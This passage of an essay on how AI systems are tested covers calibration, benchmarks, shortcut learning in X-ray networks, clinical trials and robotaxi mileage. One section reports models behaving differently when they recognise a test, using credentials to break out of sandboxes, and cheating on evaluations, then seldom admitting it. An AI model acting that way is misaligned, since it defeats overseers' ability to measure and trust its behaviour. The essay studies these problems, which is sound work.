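where $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$. In the X-ray test, 73% of the reports of pneumonia were right. If the network had attached 90% confidence to each of them, it would have been overconfident by 17 points.

A program can easily be well calibrated without being useful. One that gives every film a 10% chance of pneumonia is perfectly calibrated on a test in which 200 of 2,000 patients have the disease. The doctor also needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence when the network is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues asked AI agents to rate their own confidence after each task and found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on one set of tasks but not on another, where some of the newest models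 did worse than older ones.

Conformal prediction offers a firmer guarantee, for which the network's own probabilities need not be accurate. The network reports a set of answers, with a promise that the set will contain the right one at least, say, 95% of the time. The hospital sets aside 999 films with known diagnoses that the developers did not use in training. For each film it computes a score,

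$$s_i = 1 - (\text{probability the network gave to the true diagnosis}),$$

so that a high score means the network did badly. It sorts the scores and takes the 950th smallest, $q$, as a threshold. For a new film, the system reports every diagnosis that would have a score of $q$ or less. On an easy film the set may contain only "pneumonia", and on a hard one it may contain both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", which amounts to declining to answer.

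The proof assumes only that the 999 old films and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new film's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, though many of the sets it produces will contain both answers. The guarantee can fail for films from a new scanner, because they are no longer exchangeable with the old ones.

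The 95% is an average over patients and over possible choices of the 999 films, so the chance that a particular patient's set contains the right diagnosis may be higher or lower. Coverage can also differ greatly between groups. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, a system could cover every healthy patient and only half of the sick ones and still reach 95%. The hospital can prevent this by computing a separate threshold from films of pneumonia patients, and it can do the same for children or for portable scanners. But it has to name each group in advance and find enough films for it. Without further assumptions, no method can extend such a guarantee to every possible kind of patient and keep it useful. The hospital therefore has to choose how to divide the films, which is a practical form of the question Buijsman raised for reliabilism about which cases are comparable.

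### General-purpose models and agents

A hospital can predict next month's X-rays fairly well from last month's. The inputs to a language model, a network that generates text, are harder to predict because users can type anything, and they change what they ask as they learn what the model can do. An agent built on such a model also works with websites and databases that its own earlier actions may have altered. Nobody can draw a random sample of these systems' future uses, so developers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of written or selected tasks. Hoeffding's inequality then applies at most to further tasks of the same kind.

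Many benchmarks are small even for that purpose. Rabanser and colleagues used 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves web research and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Hoeffding's margin is about 11 points for 165 tasks and about 27 points for 26. Running each task many times does not narrow these margins much, because repeated runs add no new tasks.

Test data is also hard to keep apart from training data. Developers train language models on much of the public web, where benchmark questions often appear with their answers. A model trained on those pages can reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, and its score then resembles a score on training data. Testers call this contamination. They can write new questions and keep them private, but outsiders can rarely inspect the training data to check whether it contains questions from an old benchmark.

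Even a clean benchmark may lack construct validity, meaning that it fails to measure the ability it is named after. One cause is faulty tasks. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench had incorrect answer keys or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26. With the faulty tasks removed, the agents' accuracy was much higher, and many were also better calibrated, because some of their confident, correct answers had been counted as errors.

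In other cases a system reaches the goal without doing the task. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran five leading models 475 times each and found that all five sometimes cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). For example, they looked up answers online or probed the evaluation software for clues. A tester who counted those runs as successes would overestimate the models' skill. When asked, the models both described what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, so asking them was a weak check.

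Finally, the same request can succeed on one occasion and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues found large differences between runs of an agent even with the setting for random word choice at zero, where the model allowed it. Small rounding differences and changes in server load are enough to alter what an agent does. In their measure of outcome consistency, each task gets a score of

$$(2s - 1)^2,$$

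where $s$ is the share of successful runs on that task, and the agent's consistency is the average over all the tasks. Consider two agents that both succeed in 60% of all runs. If one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its consistency is 1. If the other succeeds in three runs out of five on every task, its consistency is 0.04. Users of the consistent agent can learn which tasks to keep away from it. The other agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts at a task, but only an 8% chance of succeeding all five times.

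Consistency was low in all 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents usually coped with simulated technical faults, such as a tool that stopped responding, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. This makes the zero-failure rule harder to apply, because a run of tests without failures in one wording may not count as evidence about another. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026 and developers have released stronger ones since, so the scores may be out of date. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

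### Systems that respond to being tested

Everything so far assumes that a system behaves the same in a test as in use when the inputs are alike. This is reasonable for the X-ray network, since a test film looks like any other film. A language model receives much more information, and its training text includes descriptions of how researchers test AI, so it may detect signs of a test and act differently because of them. Researchers call this ability to recognize a test evaluation awareness. The term need not imply consciousness, only that the model represents the situation as a test.

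Anthropic reported the problem in November 2026 in the system card, or testing report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model and its more widely available version, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also looked for suspicion that the models had not voiced. Investigators with tools for reading a network's internal activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of the transcripts, the score indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model.

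To see why this matters, let $a$ be the share of cases that a model treats as tests, $f_1$ its failure rate on those cases and $f_0$ its failure rate on the rest. Its overall failure rate is

$$a f_1 + (1-a) f_0.$$

If $a$ is close to 1 in the laboratory and close to 0 in use, laboratory tests measure $f_1$, but users experience $f_0$. More tests of the same kind would make the estimate of $f_1$ more precise without giving any information about $f_0$. Even 300,000 runs without a failure would put an upper bound only on the failure rate under observation. Better sampling of tasks would not help if the model can still tell that it is in a laboratory.

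The sandbox tests of Mythos 5.2 illustrate the difficulty. In more than 1,800 scenarios, Anthropic placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to confine it, and gave it tasks, most of which it could solve only by escaping. It used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This large improvement may well carry over to ordinary use, but some of it could come from the model getting better at recognising artificial scenarios, and the percentage alone does not show how much. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the system card gives almost no estimate of how much awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

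A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), another LessWrong writer, peralice, gave Fable 5.2 a task with a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model was also told about the test, which is different from inferring it from small clues.

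Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic tried this with an earlier model. The company's researchers identified patterns of internal activity that seemed to represent a situation as fake or suspicious, and suppressed them during the tests. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, though it still did at least as well as previous Claude models. Awareness of the tests therefore seems to have accounted for part of its improvement over those models, but the size of that part is uncertain because the model may also have recognised tests through activity the researchers had not found.

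## Tests under changed conditions

A common problem with tests is that their conditions differ from those in use. A language model that acts differently when it recognises a test is an unusual case of this. Grote and colleagues point out that statistical learning theory offers no guarantee for a network given data from a new distribution. Researchers therefore have to change the conditions on purpose and measure what happens. These stress tests have exposed many failures that held-out tests missed, but passing them shows only that a network can cope with the changes somebody thought to try.

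### What has to stay stable

Freiesleben and Grote, who call a network robust if its performance stays relatively stable when a named condition changes, also express this as a formula. For example, a hospital might require the X-ray network's accuracy $T$ to stay within three percentage points of its original value when the scanner $M$ is any of four models it may buy. If $D$ is the set of those models and $\alpha$ is the tolerance, the network is robust if

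$$d\big(T,\ T_{\mathrm{do}(M=m)}\big)\le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \text{ in } D,$$

where $d$ measures the difference and $\mathrm{do}(M=m)$ means that somebody actually installs scanner $m$. The words "for every" make this stricter than a requirement about averages. If accuracy starts at 95% and is 95%, 95%, 94% and 88% on the four scanners, the average loss is two points, but the network fails because of the last scanner.

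Freiesleben and Grote discuss four threats to robustness. The first is natural shift, as when clinics in Thailand photographed patients' eyes in poor light and a network for detecting diabetic eye disease could not grade many of the pictures. The second is a shift that the system itself causes, for example if applicants learn what a credit-scoring model rewards and change their behaviour to suit it. The third is deliberate manipulation of inputs to produce errors. The fourth, shortcut learning, is a weakness in the network rather than a change in its surroundings, and it can stay hidden until one of the other three exposes it.

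### Networks that recognised the hospital

The best-known demonstration of a shortcut in medicine involved a real version of the pneumonia network. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a network on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on new X-rays from those two places and on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network scored 0.931 on the new X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

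Much of the higher score came from recognising the hospital. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and only 1.2% of the NIH films, so about 92% of the films with pneumonia in the joint test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the films without it came from the NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film. Given a random pair of films, one with pneumonia and one without, it ranks them correctly if the first is from Mount Sinai and the second is from the NIH, which happens about 73% of the time ($0.92 \times 0.80$). In most other pairs, both films come from the same hospital, so they tie and count as half right. Zech and colleagues found that this program had an AUC of 0.861. When they tested their network on each hospital separately, so that recognising the hospital could not help, its AUC was only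 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

They also showed that the difference in pneumonia rates could cause the problem. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. A network trained with a 5% rate at both hospitals scored 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. A network trained with rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH scored 0.899 at those hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. A held-out test from the two training hospitals would have favoured the second network, even though it was worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana.

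Masking suspicious margins, as Krishnan advised, would not have been enough here. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai films. Metal markers in the corners helped, but in a sample of NIH films, an average of about 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. Using films from only one hospital might not have solved the problem either, since a network also distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency films from its ward films without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

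The evidence that the AUC dropped in Indiana is stronger than the evidence for how much it dropped. Only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so the true AUC there could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The hospitals also labelled their films by different methods, so some of the apparent errors may have been disagreements about what counts as pneumonia.

### Shortcuts that an external test can miss

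The Covid-19 detectors that Vandenburgh discusses could rely on shortcuts even more easily. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a detector the way several other teams had. Their 408 positive films came from scientific publications and websites and their 112,120 negative films from the NIH, so any visible difference between the two sources was a perfect clue to the diagnosis. The network lost half of its predictive performance on films from Spain.

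DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible causes. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did a network trained only on films from one Spanish region. The drop also persisted when they counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid in it. They then swapped the markers showing left and right between a positive and a negative film. This multiplied the odds of Covid that the network gave the negative film by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size usually had a much smaller effect.

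A network can score well at a new hospital and still rely on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. If more men than women have Covid in both places, a network that relies partly on sex will keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detects the tube could do well on every hospital's archived X-rays but miss untreated patients in an emergency department, who are the ones needing a diagnosis. A tester can expose this by comparing X-rays with and without tubes, but someone first has to suspect the tube. Explanations of single outputs sometimes raise that suspicion.

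### Networks that tie on the test and differ in use

In these cases the training data rewarded the shortcut. A network can also go wrong when the data merely fail to rule out a bad solution. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do about equally well on a held-out test.

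They illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person infects others at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}.$$

Early data determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. Infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day both with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 5$ and with $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$, so both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 6% of the population is infected in the first version and about 30% in the second.

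To find out whether deep networks have the same problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the initial weights. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, but the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the same images. A copy's score on the standard test did not predict its score on the altered images well.

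They found similar effects in systems closer to practical use. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease performed alike on images from the camera types used in training, but their performance varied more on images from a new type. They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they differed widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

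This matters for justification because of what a test score can and cannot support. Suppose training could have produced either of two X-ray networks, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with a true accuracy of 95% on films from the old scanner. Network $f_1$ relies on the lungs, and $f_2$ relies partly on the old scanner's contrast, so that on a new scanner $f_1$ would still be right 95% of the time and $f_2$ only 76%. The hospital has one of them and doesn't know which. If $E$ is the test score, Bayes' theorem gives

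$$\frac{P(f_1\mid E)}{P(f_2\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid f_1)}{P(E\mid f_2)}\times\frac{P(f_1)}{P(f_2)}.$$

Both networks were equally likely to get that score, so the first fraction on the right equals 1, and the odds that the hospital has the good network are the same after the test as before. Testing a million more films from the old scanner would not change those odds, because the two networks have the same accuracy on such films. To justify relying on the network with the new scanner, the hospital needs either a test on films on which $f_1$ and $f_2$ perform differently or an independent reason to think that training is more likely to produce $f_1$ than $f_2$.

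The experiments therefore support Duede's claim that networks with equal scores can behave differently in use, and Scorzato's worry about details such as the initial weights. They also imply that a stress test certifies only the trained network it was run on, so developers who retrain the network have to repeat the test even if they follow exactly the same recipe.

But differences between seeds explain only a small part of these failures. The 50 classifiers averaged 19.7% on the pixelated images, a loss of 56 points, which is far larger than the differences between them. Choosing the best of the 50 would have helped the hospital a little, but it would still have had a bad network. D'Amour and colleagues note that changing the seed explores only some of the networks that could have scored equally well on the test, so a different training recipe might have produced a much better one.

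### Inputs altered on purpose

Random alterations, such as noise from a worn detector, are much less dangerous than alterations somebody has designed. A simplified network that multiplies each pixel by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results shows why. If an attacker changes every pixel by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

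With random directions, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical effect is only

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and weights of equal size, the designed change has 224 times the effect of the random one. Deep networks are more complicated, but many respond to very small changes in roughly this way. Researchers call the resulting inputs adversarial examples. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues described how noise too faint for a person to see could make a network classify a harmless mole as malignant with high confidence.

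An attacker does not always need access to a network's weights, because an image designed to fool one network often fools another. Developers can add adversarial examples to the training data, but such defences tend to work only against some attacks. Proofs can sometimes show that no sufficiently small change to a given image will fool the network.

A network that fails on these examples may still make few errors in ordinary use. According to the most common interpretation, as Grote and colleagues report it, the network has learned features that people cannot perceive but that help predict the answer. Such features may work well on unaltered images. The seriousness of the threat therefore depends on whether anyone has the motive and opportunity to alter the inputs. The threat is serious for a spam filter, and for a medical system if a clinic can bill for more treatment when the diagnosis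 is cancer. It is less serious for a hospital reading its own X-rays.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

The failures described so far occurred in research, but problems also arose in hospitals, many of which adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outsiders had tested it. Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released the first version in 2018. The model was a form of logistic regression, much simpler than a deep network, so the problems of external validation also arise outside deep learning.

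*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Alerts are most useful for patients with sepsis whom doctors have not treated in time, but the model identified only 183 such patients, 7% of the 2,552 with sepsis.

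Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the lower accuracy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed. Singh thought Epic had used a different definition of sepsis, not that its analysis was wrong. An external validation can reveal a problem with what a model was trained to predict, as well as a change in the patients. The results also varied widely from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs for this version from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

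Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, based on decision trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it did better at every site. But each site had first adjusted it using local data, so the study doesn't show how well an unadjusted model would transfer. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied the threshold of 37 from another site could miss many more patients than expected. Even with local thresholds, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

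The model's alerts may also have affected its score. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* warns of a similar problem in retraining Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system whose alerts may prompt doctors to treat patients who never develop sepsis. The records alone may not show whether the alert was false or the treatment prevented sepsis.

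### How far the problem has shrunk

Larger networks trained on more varied data generally perform better under changed conditions. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger network first trained on a huge separate collection of images. BiT raised accuracy from 75.9% to 86.2% on the standard test, and from 25.9% to 52.0% on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Underspecification remained, however, since two copies of BiT that differed only in their final stage of training disagreed on about 6% of the standard images and 25% of the ObjectNet images.

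BiT is now an old network, but later systems have the same problem. Many of the AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested in 2026 did worse when someone merely reworded an instruction. In medicine, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a Covid-19 network's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, collected over a period that ended almost a year later. According to the review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, Sepsis Watch performed strongly across several health systems, though such results are still uncommon. Scale, better data and local adjustment have reduced the losses, but not reliably enough for a hospital to assume a new system will work there without testing it.

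### Changes nobody listed

To stress-test the network, the hospital can break down its existing results by group, such as children or patients imaged with portable scanners. It can also collect films under new conditions, or alter one feature of a film and check whether the diagnosis changes. With enough films from each condition, the hospital can apply the mathematics of held-out tests to each one separately. It can then estimate the network's accuracy for every scanner it has tried, but those estimates don't cover other scanners.

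Testing at many hospitals helps, but the relevant sample size is then the number of hospitals. The calculation for clean runs of films also applies to hospitals. If a tester picks four hospitals at random and the network performs acceptably at all of them, it could still fail at as many as 53% of all hospitals, because a failure share that high would produce four passes 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the network fails at fewer than one hospital in twenty, the tester needs 59 passes in a row. The Epic study covered more than 200,000 visits but only four health systems, which were not picked at random.

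Conditions also need to be tested in combination, because a network that works on children's X-rays and on X-rays from portable scanners may still fail on children's X-rays from portable scanners. Ten conditions with two possible values each produce 1,024 combinations, so testers usually have to choose the ones that seem most likely or most dangerous.

Automated searches for shortcuts also depend on which clues people choose to look for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of clue. The networks could predict the diagnosis from differences in sharpness and contrast in one public collection of Covid X-rays, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This is good evidence for careful curation, though it concerns only those two clues. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's system stored X-rays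 with the colours inverted, so air looked white instead of black. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they looked through the images by hand, after their network had learned to tell the departments apart.

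## Randomised trials and operating records

Daily use exposes a network to changes that no stress test included, and people can count the outcomes. Medical researchers run randomised trials that compare patients treated with and without the network. Operators of driverless cars record crashes over millions of miles. Both groups can collect their evidence without knowing how the network works.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

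In 2019 Alex John London argued against requiring neural networks used in medicine to be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks doctors were right to use both because the benefits were well established. Plausible medical theories have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that it did not. Doctors hoped that beta-carotene and retinol would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial, people who took them developed the disease more often than those who did not. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where causal knowledge is incomplete, and that a blanket preference for simpler but less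 accurate models would lead to more deaths.

Randomisation is what allows a trial to do without a theory. A lottery decides which patients get the treatment, so the two groups differ only by chance in age, wealth, severity of illness and anything else that was settled beforehand. The trial estimates

$$\text{average effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y_0],$$

where $Y_1$ is a patient's outcome with the treatment and $Y_0$ the same patient's outcome without it. No patient reveals both, but each group's average estimates one of the two terms, and the calculation doesn't require any knowledge of the mechanism.

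London also draws a different lesson from the network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthmatics usually got intensive care, so the mistake would be to use the ratings to decide who needs care. London would therefore restrict each network to the decisions it has been tested for, much as regulators approve a drug for listed conditions. This restriction is sensible, but a trial that let the network decide whom to admit would have exposed the danger only after some asthmatic patients had gone home, whereas inspecting the network's rule could have exposed it beforehand.

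The comparison with drugs also sets a high standard. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail there, although they all looked promising in the laboratory. If networks resemble drugs, a good result on a held-out test should count for about as much as a good laboratory result. Few networks had been tested further by 2021. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (Genin and Grote, 2021) discussed only seven completed trials in real clinics, most with four to eight doctors.

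### The MASAI trial

The largest test of London's approach so far took place in Swedish breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other group, the AI program Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Transpara also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

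The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these are new, and others the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it, a ratio of 0.88. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 cases with AI support and 93 without it.

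A difference of 11 cases between two groups of about 53,000 women could easily be luck. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval depends only on the ratio and the two counts:

$$0.88 \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/82 + 1/93}} \approx 0.65 \ \text{to}\ 1.18.$$

The trial's results are compatible with AI support reducing interval cancers by as much as 35% or increasing them by as much as 18%. If AI support made no difference, about 41% of such trials would show a gap at least this large.

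Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, here 20%. AI-supported reading passed narrowly, because the top of the confidence interval, 1.18, was below 1.20. The trial would have shown that AI-supported reading was better only if the whole interval had been below 1. If AI support does prevent 12% of interval cancers, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of showing it.

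Many reports nevertheless announced a 12% reduction. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) credited AI-assisted screening with the reduction, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) wrote of "significant decreases". Lund University's "12 per cent fewer" correctly describes what happened in the trial, but it does not reliably predict what would happen to the next 100,000 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* was more careful and called the reduction nonsignificant.

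The margin is a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. A 20% increase would mean one additional interval cancer for roughly every 2,800 women screened. In return, the radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do, which matters because their specialty is short of staff.

There was stronger evidence of improvement in sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught. It was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, so the two sensitivities are

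$$\frac{338}{338+82} = 80.5\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{262}{262+93} = 73.8\%.$$

Most of the gain comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. With 93 interval cancers in both groups, the first figure would still have been 78.4%.

Whether finding those additional cancers is a benefit is harder to determine. Counting both kinds, the AI group had about 65 more cancers than the control group, although random assignment should have made the groups nearly alike. AI-supported reading may have found some tumours several years earlier, when they were easier to treat. It may also have found some that would never have caused harm, which doctors call overdiagnosis. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the European panel takes as a sign of benefit. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the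 trial's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

### Testing a workflow

A drug acts on the patient's body, whereas a network like Transpara produces an assessment that a doctor may ignore. The MASAI trial therefore tested the program together with the radiologists and the rule for assigning a second reader. The same program might do better or worse with other radiologists.

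An accurate program can fail to improve doctors' diagnoses. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The result is compatible with London's call for trials with outcomes that matter to patients, but it weakens the argument that preferring a less accurate model must lead to more deaths. A slightly less accurate network might help patients more if doctors can tell when to overrule it, and a trial could compare it with the more accurate one.

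Genin and Grote want trials to control for the doctors too, because the doctors are part of what is being tested. They cite a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues in which dermatologists diagnosed skin cancer with a program's help. Inexperienced dermatologists tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis, even when they had been confident in it. Experienced ones usually changed their minds only when unsure, and benefited little. They rarely gave up a confident diagnosis, and when they did, the program's advice tended to mislead them. A trial with mostly junior doctors would therefore exaggerate the benefit for more experienced ones.

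In a small trial, all the senior doctors can end up in the same group by chance. If three senior and three junior doctors draw lots for three places with AI support, this will happen one time in ten. Genin and Grote recommend assigning patients to doctors first and then drawing lots for each patient to decide whether the doctor uses AI support. Researchers can then compare each doctor's results with and without it.

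Doctors who know that they are being compared with a machine may also try harder than usual. Drug trials avoid this kind of problem with a placebo, but an AI assistant is difficult to hide. Wang and colleagues tried to do so in a 2020 trial of a program that spots growths during colonoscopy, by giving the control group a sham program that raised alerts at bubbles and faeces. Genin and Grote object that this compared assisted doctors with distracted ones, and so probably exaggerated the program's value. They suggest having a human in another room produce the control group's alerts, or giving everyone the real program but varying how often it intervenes.

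Short trials also mostly record how doctors behave while a tool is new to them. Doctors may later learn to ignore it or rely on it too much. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who had been using AI routinely in colonoscopy. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but a trial lasting a few weeks could not detect such a decline.

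Researchers must also choose what to count. In another colonoscopy trial, AI support raised the share of patients with a detected growth from 40.4% to 54.8%, but the gain was mainly in small growths. Genin and Grote doubt that finding more small growths prevents much cancer, and finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment. Interval cancers are a better measure because screening is meant to prevent them.

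Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, accept the comparison with drugs as a source of research methods but not as proof that the same trials suit both. They follow London and Kimmelman, who hold that a drug is therapeutic only in combination with information about dose, timing, suitable patients and expected outcomes. Much of drug development consists of finding the limits within which this combination works. Ratti and Zuchowski propose that a network come with equivalent information about the conditions under which it works (including its users, hardware and data), how well it performs under them and what it is for. A hospital could then check whether its own circumstances match.

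It is probably harder to decide which circumstances matter for a network than for a drug. Pharmacologists know that age and kidney function often change a drug's effect, so they can ask about them. But nobody had a reason to ask whether an emergency department stored its X-rays with inverted colours until Zech and colleagues looked through their images.

The record of mammography programs supports this caution. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, found an average AUC of about 0.89 for programs working alone. But the expected AUC in a new setting ranged from 0.73 to 0.96, and neither the year nor the design of the studies explained the spread. MASAI tested one program in one country, with one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Its result is good evidence for similar screening programmes,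 but a clinic with novice readers and different machines would need its own evidence.

### Counting miles

There is no lottery that assigns journeys to human or driverless cars. The evidence for driverless cars comes instead from operating records, which have to be very long if the accidents in question are rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how far a fleet would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as American drivers. Those drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the zero-failure rule gives

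$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years.

Driving that far seemed out of reach in 2016, but Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now almost done it. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, 50 million of them since March. This total doesn't answer Kalra and Paddock's question. A single fatal crash would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's distance, too few for a useful comparison, and Waymo does not yet publish a separate result for fatal crashes.

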